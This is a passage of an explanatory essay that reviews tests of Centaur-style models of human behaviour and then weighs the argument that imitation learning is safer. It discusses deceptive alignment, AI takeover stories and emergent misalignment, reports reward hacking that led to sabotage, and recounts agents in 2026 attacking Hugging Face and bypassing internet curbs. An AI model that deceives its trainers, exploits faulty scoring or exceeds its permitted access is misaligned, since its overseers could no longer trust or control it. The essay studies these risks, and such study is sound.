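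These results are consistent with the good scores on held-out people. Psych-101 includes memory tests with digits, and Centaur predicted people's responses in them better than the cognitive model did. But ordinary tests rarely go far beyond what people can remember, so the recordings probably contain few examples of people failing to recall 256 digits. A language model can look back at every digit in its input, and nothing in the training would have taught Centaur to stop.

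Binz and colleagues had earlier used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took, and this worked better than using Llama's uncertainty or the cognitive models'. A separate formula, fitted to people's real times, turned the uncertainty into a prediction. Centaur can therefore help predict which choices take people longer and still produce impossible times when it generates them itself.

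*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the original tests of Centaur were not severe enough and that predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because the model provides no mechanism for how people think.

Binz and colleagues had offered a partial answer in their original paper. They took a study in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not. They used these choices to work out how to improve the rule, which then fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand.

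Other critics asked whether Centaur uses information about the task at all. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in four tasks with "Please choose option A". Live Science reports that Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct under the old instructions. Ding compares this to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers without understanding the subject. Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy in some tasks when it received only a person's earlier choices.

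Testing on new people can't rule out such shortcuts, because a pattern in the order of choices can work equally well for new participants in the same experiment. The tests on new tasks are stronger evidence, but Liu and Ding did not address them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider project but do "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication.

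### What smaller models use to make their predictions

In August 2026, a study of smaller models tested the shortcut explanation on many more tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 language models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion adjustable numbers. They then removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

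share retained = (log k − loss with text removed) / (log k − loss with full text)

Here k is the number of possible answers, and log k is the loss from guessing. With two answers, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the model's loss is 0.50 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions, it retains 0.16 / 0.19, or about 84%, of its advantage over guessing.

| Text the model received | Share retained |
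|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with the details of what people saw and the feedback hidden | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

A negative share means the model did worse than guessing. On average, therefore, earlier choices alone were not enough to predict better than guessing, and the models' predictions depended heavily on what participants had seen and the feedback they had received.

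The result also supports part of Liu and Ding's criticism. Removing the instructions lowered performance by only 16%, probably because the task is usually clear from the rest of the session. Training on such sessions does little to teach a model to follow the instructions closely, so the model can easily go wrong when only the instructions change.

Oh and Gobet tested their own models rather than the original Centaur. They also hid the details without retraining the models, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording. Training new models on the shortened text would show how much a person's earlier choices can predict.

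Shuffling the order of past trials should change the predictions only if the trials depend on each other. It barely changed them when people picked the odd one out of three objects, where each trial was independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

Model size made little difference on familiar experiments. Eight of the models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur had a loss of 0.524. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models had losses between 0.788 and 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 trained models beat the best untrained model on the new experiments, so training on many human choices did not guarantee better predictions in new tasks.

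Oh and Gobet suggest using the small models to estimate noise ceilings for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. The similar scores may reflect a limit on how predictable people are. But all the models learned in much the same way, so the limit could also come from the method, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge.

### CORE, a model built from known principles

Two of Centaur's developers, Binz and Schulz (2026), have since tried to meet the demand for a mechanism. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, they built CORE, a model based on long-established ideas about memory and learning. It has about 450,000 adjustable numbers, and they trained it on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments.

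CORE converts the text of a session into speech sounds and passes them through six layers of memory. At each step, a layer lets old memories fade and stores the difference between what happened and what its memory predicted. In a simplified form, with a single number and no fading:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

If the model predicts four points from a slot machine but receives ten, a learning rate of 0.5 raises its prediction to seven. CORE sets its learning rate and its rate of forgetting based on the current context.

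CORE's average loss was 0.44 on 597,873 choices from sessions kept out of its training, compared with 0.55 for a standard network of similar design and 0.65 for Centaur. It beat Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. This comparison probably favours CORE because it had trained on other sessions from the same experiments, whereas Centaur had trained on the older and smaller Psych-101 dataset.

Binz and Schulz also had CORE complete whole experiments and checked whether it reproduced the effects that the original studies had reported in people. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects (75%), including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement. CORE was trained only on experiments, so it lacks the everyday knowledge that many of the language and social tasks require.

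Six of the missed effects were in the right direction but too weak to be statistically significant. When Binz and Schulz drew new samples from the original participants, some of these effects reappeared in only 65% to 85% of cases. A perfect copy would therefore also miss some of them, so a count of reproduced effects needs a noise ceiling as well.

CORE partly meets the critics' objections, since removing a part of it shows what that part contributes. With one layer of memory instead of six, for example, it reproduced only 22 effects. But Binz and Schulz concede that its detailed computations are still hard to interpret, and it has no mechanism for planning ahead.

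### Predicting how programmers read code

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on tasks much further from its training, using nine published studies in which people read computer code and, for instance, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur's average loss was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama, and it did significantly better in seven of the nine studies. Llama did slightly better in one, on code patterns that often confuse people.

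Centaur's lead over Llama grew when Lehmen and colleagues removed each participant's earlier tasks and answers, and shrank when they removed the code or the task description. This is evidence that Centaur's lead doesn't come only from patterns in people's earlier answers.

But Centaur's lead also grew sharply when Lehmen and colleagues removed all three kinds of information. They think this is because most of the answers were single characters, a format that was common in Centaur's training data. Some of its advantage therefore comes from training on the answer format. Nearly half of the responses were readability ratings from a single study, which has a large influence on the overall average. Lehmen and colleagues include neither a noise ceiling nor a model built for programmers, so it is unclear how close Centaur comes to the best possible prediction.

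### A procedure for testing a copy

These studies suggest a series of tests, each of which can expose a failure that the earlier ones miss. The table applies them to a copy of human drivers.

| Test | Example | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold out people | Use drivers who were not in the training data | The copy has learned individual habits |
| 2. Hold out tasks | Train without roundabouts, then test on them | The copy works only in familiar tasks |
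| 3. Change the instructions | Ask for the most comfortable trip instead of the fastest | The copy ignores what it is told to do |
| 4. Change what people would respond to | Move the cyclist closer to the junction | The copy relies on some other cue |
| 5. Look for abilities no person has | Make a child run out and time the braking | The copy lacks human limits |
| 6. Let the copy run its own sequence | Have it drive whole routes in a simulator | Errors build up, or the spread of behaviour is wrong |

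The developer should first estimate the noise ceiling by having some drivers repeat the same simulated junctions. In the later tests, people need to face the same changes as the copy. Otherwise, the developer can only guess what people would do. Some drivers, for example, might ignore a request for a comfortable trip.

The fourth test should also include changes that people would ignore, such as a different dashboard colour, to catch a copy that relies on misleading cues like the brake light.

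For the fifth test, the developer has to choose tasks that are too hard for people, because easy tasks won't reveal whether the copy lacks human limits. People need about a quarter of a second to react even in a simple game, so a copy that brakes within a few milliseconds isn't behaving like a person. Such fast braking would be welcome in a real car, but it would make the roads in a traffic simulation look safer than they are.

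The sixth test should compare the spread of behaviour across drives as well as the average.

The number of people matters more than the number of choices in these tests, as it does in training. Binz and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if all 992,867 test responses were independent, although at most about 6,000 people made them. Centaur's lead would probably still be significant if the calculation accounted for repeated responses from the same person, but a small lead in a test with 20 drivers might not be.

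A copy of one volunteer needs a different first test, since there are no other people to hold out. The developer can hold out the data from her most recent months, and then record her in tasks she has never done before. Psych-101 and its larger successor, Psych-201, can't be used for this because, as Oh and Gobet point out, neither follows the same person from one experiment to another. Somebody would have to record the same people in many different tasks.

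## Judging the claim that imitation is the safer method

A system trained to imitate human drivers could pass all six tests and still do something no driver would do in an untested situation. Such failures matter more as systems become more capable. Some researchers nevertheless argue that a system trained only to imitate people is very unlikely to cause human extinction, however advanced it becomes, and that learning from outcomes offers no such assurance.

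### Cohen and Hutter's argument

The most detailed case comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. It has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did.
2. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell from a human.
3. An advanced imitator is hard to tell from a human, because that is what its training aims at.

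It follows that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. This conclusion doesn't cover accidents, fraud or bias. An imitator trained on a driver who brakes late could still kill a cyclist. Cohen and Hutter also limit the conclusion to imitation. They see a serious danger in systems that plan far ahead and learn to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat those systems separately from imitators.

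Christiano gives a simpler reason to expect imitation to be safer. An imitator won't deliberately do something its demonstrator wouldn't, while a system trained on people's ratings may find an inventive and harmful way to raise its score. This argument only compares the two methods. Evidence such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face supports its claim about systems trained on ratings.

### Six counter-arguments and the replies

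Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite view. In most of them, a part of the imitator pursues its own aim and takes over the whole system's behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. By the same argument, a good predictor of people needs the goal of accuracy to choose what to attend to, and control over humanity's resources would help with almost any goal. This challenges the third premise, because a system that seized control to improve its predictions would no longer act like a person. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part directing attention has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A model limited to that calculation explains everything this part has observed and is simpler than one that includes effects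 on the outside world, so the part would have no reason to try to influence anything outside the calculation. Their reply is fairly convincing for a system that learns from fixed recordings, but less so for one that keeps training while it acts, because its earlier outputs affect what it has to predict later.

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, many of those programs would simulate universes, some containing beings with reasons to influence the predictions. The beings could reproduce human behaviour for a long time and then insert a mistake that serves their aims. This is another objection to the third premise. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to guess which data to reproduce.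 A program that picks the data directly from the same candidates makes the same guess without simulating any beings, so it is simpler and gets more weight.

Christiano had disputed a similar point in the comments on Cohen's 2021 post, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argued that the beings could influence many possible outputs at once and ignore those they couldn't control. Cohen answered that intelligence doesn't help anyone guess something unknowable. The dispute is still open, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how one sceptic came to agree partly with Christiano. But nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and according to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

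Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible model trained on their decisions should learn something close to their planning, but probably not identical to it. For example, a person might plan a few years ahead, and the model might learn the same planning without the time limit. Unlimited planning could favour gaining power as a means to many ends, and the third premise would then fail. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all its training data, and nobody in that data plans without a time limit.

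Krueger himself had raised doubts, including that small copying errors might be harmless. In a later exchange with Cohen, he suggested that a neural network may learn planning in general before it learns the limits people put on their planning, which would make the network dangerous for a time. If so, training could end before the network had learned the limits that apply in unusual situations.

The fourth argument comes from Gwern Branwen's short story about an AI takeover, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). Cohen and Hutter take from it the idea that an imitator of text might treat its own recent actions as the start of a story about a superintelligence, and continue the story. This challenges the second premise, because people do write such stories, so writing one wouldn't distinguish the imitator from a person. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless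 somebody deliberately starts such a story. Even then, human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful copy of one wouldn't produce a plan that works. This reply depends on the author's ignorance rather than good motives, and it is weaker if a copy can combine what thousands of authors know.

Yudkowsky's other argument, from 2023, is that a system that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. The system might use that ability for its own ends, which would contradict the third premise. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside an imitator receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a plan. If it works out how somebody would order computer parts by email, no parts arrive unless something sends the emails, and the argument includes no reason for the imitator to carry out the plan instead of using it to predict the person. Software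 that lets a model send emails doesn't change this much, because the emails would still be the ones it predicts the person would send.

The last argument is *deceptive alignment*, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network might contain a part with its own aim that imitates people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its aim once the system is in use. The third premise would then hold in every test and fail afterwards. Cohen and Hutter give two main replies:

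- Such a part would need to know that it will still exist after the next training step. Nothing about predicting people requires this, so training has no reason to produce it.
- During training, its only job is to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would do the job equally well, so training should gradually wear the deceptive part away.

The first reply is weaker for a language model because its training text includes descriptions of how developers train language models. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the second reply is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deception could happen, and took their examples from reinforcement learning.

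These replies make it seem unlikely that a hidden part of an imitator would suddenly take over. But none of the six arguments is against the first premise, and they omit some weaknesses in the other two.

### What people would do with unusual power

Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, but this may be because nobody has been able to. The recordings contain no one who had the opportunity and turned it down. The claim that very few people would accept extinction is easier to defend, because extinction would kill everyone they know. But even if that claim is true, a copy could still take control and rule badly without killing everyone.

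A model that imitates many people also copies the differences between them. Suppose one demonstrator in 1,000 would seize power given a realistic chance. If the model reproduces this mix, with each session resembling a different demonstrator, it would do the same in about ten of every 10,000 sessions that offered such a chance. The developer could leave such people out of the training data, but couldn't identify them from ordinary recordings.

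### Many fast copies

Even an exact copy of a trustworthy person differs from that person if a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If 10,000 copies worked day and night at ten times a person's speed, they would do the same amount of work as 420,000 people working 40 hours a week. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that imitators learn from almost all written text, rather than from one person, and can use tools such as high-speed search. It argues that an AI with a motive to replicate itself might surpass human abilities through replication alone.

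This weakens the second premise, because each action could look human even if the combined result did not. Copies of one policy would also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In an office of 10,000 people, somebody usually refuses an improper order, but the copies may all obey it.

Being able to easily tell a copy from a human also helps only if something checks the copy's actions before they take effect. In a comment on Krueger's post, a reader suggested that a second model, trained to tell the copy from the person, could detect a dangerous plan. Krueger doubted that developers would have a good enough checking model by the time they needed one.

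### Abilities that prediction may require

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that language models learn a task harder than being human. A doctor copies a blood test result from a sheet, but a model predicting the doctor's note must infer the result from the symptoms, which can take more medical skill than the doctor used.

If Yudkowsky is right, an imitator might acquire abilities that none of its demonstrators had. A commenter on the same essay agrees that the task isn't capped at human level but calls some of the reasoning confused. We also can't infer much about actual models from the difficulty of perfect prediction, because their predictions are far from perfect.

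Extra ability doesn't by itself make the imitator act differently from people. If it uses its medical skill only to predict what the doctor would write, the third premise still holds. The danger is that a user or further training could redirect the same skill. For example, Jiao and colleagues retrained the last layer of a chess model, which turned its poor moves into good ones.

### Good averages and rare cases

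The third premise is that an advanced imitator imitates well, but developers usually measure this as an average. Suppose that in one decision in a million, an imitator has a 50% chance of doing something disastrous that its demonstrator would never do. This raises its average log loss by 0.69 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0000007, which is too small for any ordinary test to detect.

If the copies make ten million decisions a day, they will cause about five disasters a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent test decisions without a disaster. The test would also have to include the situations that lead to disasters, which is hard when nobody knows what they are.

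This problem has been observed in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

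The effect almost disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the change came from the apparent reason for writing it. Developers who record people's decisions but not their reasons should therefore be cautious about what a model will learn.

Later studies found the effect in other models and with other data. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50%. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reached about 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI linked the effect to an internal pattern associated with unpleasant characters.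 They restored normal behaviour by training on only a few hundred harmless examples.

These results may mean that the models imitated too well. Somebody who secretly plants security flaws may be malicious in other ways, and the models may have copied that kind of person. Even if this is right, developers still have a problem, because a test limited to coding would not have revealed the hostile answers.

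The results don't show that learning from outcomes is safer. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to exploit faulty scoring in programming tasks also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. None of these experiments comes close to testing a claim about extinction. They concern the general assumption behind the third premise, that good imitation in familiar cases carries over to unfamiliar ones.

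### Byrnes's objection about open-ended learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that a pure imitator could do the work people want from advanced AI. Adults keep learning as they work, and a scientist who spends five years on a problem may discover things nobody knew before. A trained model's parameters stay fixed unless something updates them, so a system doing such work needs a way to keep learning.

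Byrnes leaves open what this would be, but reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. If the updates raise a score, the training is no longer designed to make the system hard to distinguish from a human, and Cohen and Hutter's third premise is no longer supported. Without updates, the system remains a pure imitator, but people who want new discoveries will probably build something else.

There are several possible answers.

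- A model can learn from its input without changing its adjustable numbers, as Centaur did when it adapted to each participant. A model trained on long enough recordings might copy how people learn over months. However, everything it had learned would have to fit in its input, and few recordings follow anyone through years of research.
- Developers can keep recording people as they learn, and keep training the imitator on the new recordings. This preserves the argument for safety, but the system can't discover anything before people do.
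- Christiano suggests letting the demonstrators use AI assistants. A copy of a person with an assistant could become the next assistant, and so on, so performance might go far beyond that of an unaided person. Whether this would make use of everything AI can do is, in his view, still an open question. Errors in each copy could also pass into the next.
- *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, proposes asking a model to predict people it has never seen, such as researchers in some imagined future. It considers this potentially as safe as imitation and more capable, though still limited to what some conceivable human could do.
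- Cole Wyeth argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as computers improve, and could do safety research itself. He concedes that people would still need to work out how it could improve itself safely.

Byrnes's objection is strongest against the idea that developers can have both advantages at once. Continued recording keeps the system close to people but limits what it can discover. The more ambitious answers to the objection depend on very accurate copies of people doing things that no recording shows, and the evidence for accurate copying is weakest there.

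### Whether richer recordings would make imitation safer

Supporters of lifelogging and brain recording argue that more faithful copies would also be safer. This is true only if the extra data make the copy more faithful in dangerous situations. The planned lifelogging video would show a lot of cooking and commuting, but it would not show anyone controlling thousands of fast copies of themselves. It might teach a model more about ordinary honesty and caution, which could carry over to such a situation, but no experiment has tested this.

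Brain data could also help if they revealed why somebody acted. The insecure-code experiments suggest that reasons strongly affect what a model learns. But asking people for their reasons would probably work better. If a volunteer becomes careless or cruel under pressure, a better recording also makes the copy more likely to do the same.

A developer could test the claim by training two copies of a model on the same decisions, one with the extra signals and one without, then running both in simulated emergencies kept out of the training data. The developer should report how often each copy does something none of the volunteers would do, as well as how often it correctly predicts their decisions.

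### Systems trained on outcomes after imitation

Imitation is more common than the name suggests. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that image recognition, translation and transcription systems learned to copy people's labels, translations and transcripts. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to such systems, though hardly anyone considered them a threat to humanity.

The claim that imitation is safer applies much less to current chatbots and AI agents, because developers train them on outcomes after the imitation stage. These systems also don't imitate only humans. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned partly by imitating its own solutions.

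The argument may not extend to these systems, even with the penalty for moving away from the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what a person would do, so it gives some probability even to actions that the person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then exploit that uncertainty.

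Suppose a person would never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The action earns 10 points more than the alternatives, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy, by the formula used earlier for the scoring error, takes the harmful action 96% of the time. If the imitator had given the action a probability of zero, the penalty would have ruled it out.

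One proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the person for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Go | 0.30 | 0.199 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful action | 0 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0 |
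| Ask the person | – | – | – | 0.25 |

The harmful action gets no probability because one plausible model rules it out. Cohen and colleagues argue that a penalty for departing from such an imitator's behaviour could prevent any action that the demonstrators never attempt. They also admit that nobody knows how to build a practical version and that no leading language model uses one. Their negative results are also limited because they concern Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of very careful reasoning, so they take the results as a warning about more capable systems.

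### The training pauses of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their reinforcement learning for safety reasons. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

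These decisions show that both companies considered some of this training risky enough to justify a costly delay, but they are weak evidence that imitation would have been safer. OpenAI's pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents had tools and network access, and about 1,200 copies ran together. An imitator with the same tools might have caused less trouble, but neither company published a comparison that tested this. Anthropic also halted its external cybersecurity evaluations, which test a model without training it by either method.

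A wider pause in September makes the role of the training method harder to isolate, because it covers what the models can do in use as well as how they learn. OpenAI said it would stop other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A developer could separate the effects of training method and tool use by giving an imitator and a system trained on outcomes the same tools and tasks in a sealed test network, and counting how often each goes beyond its instructions.
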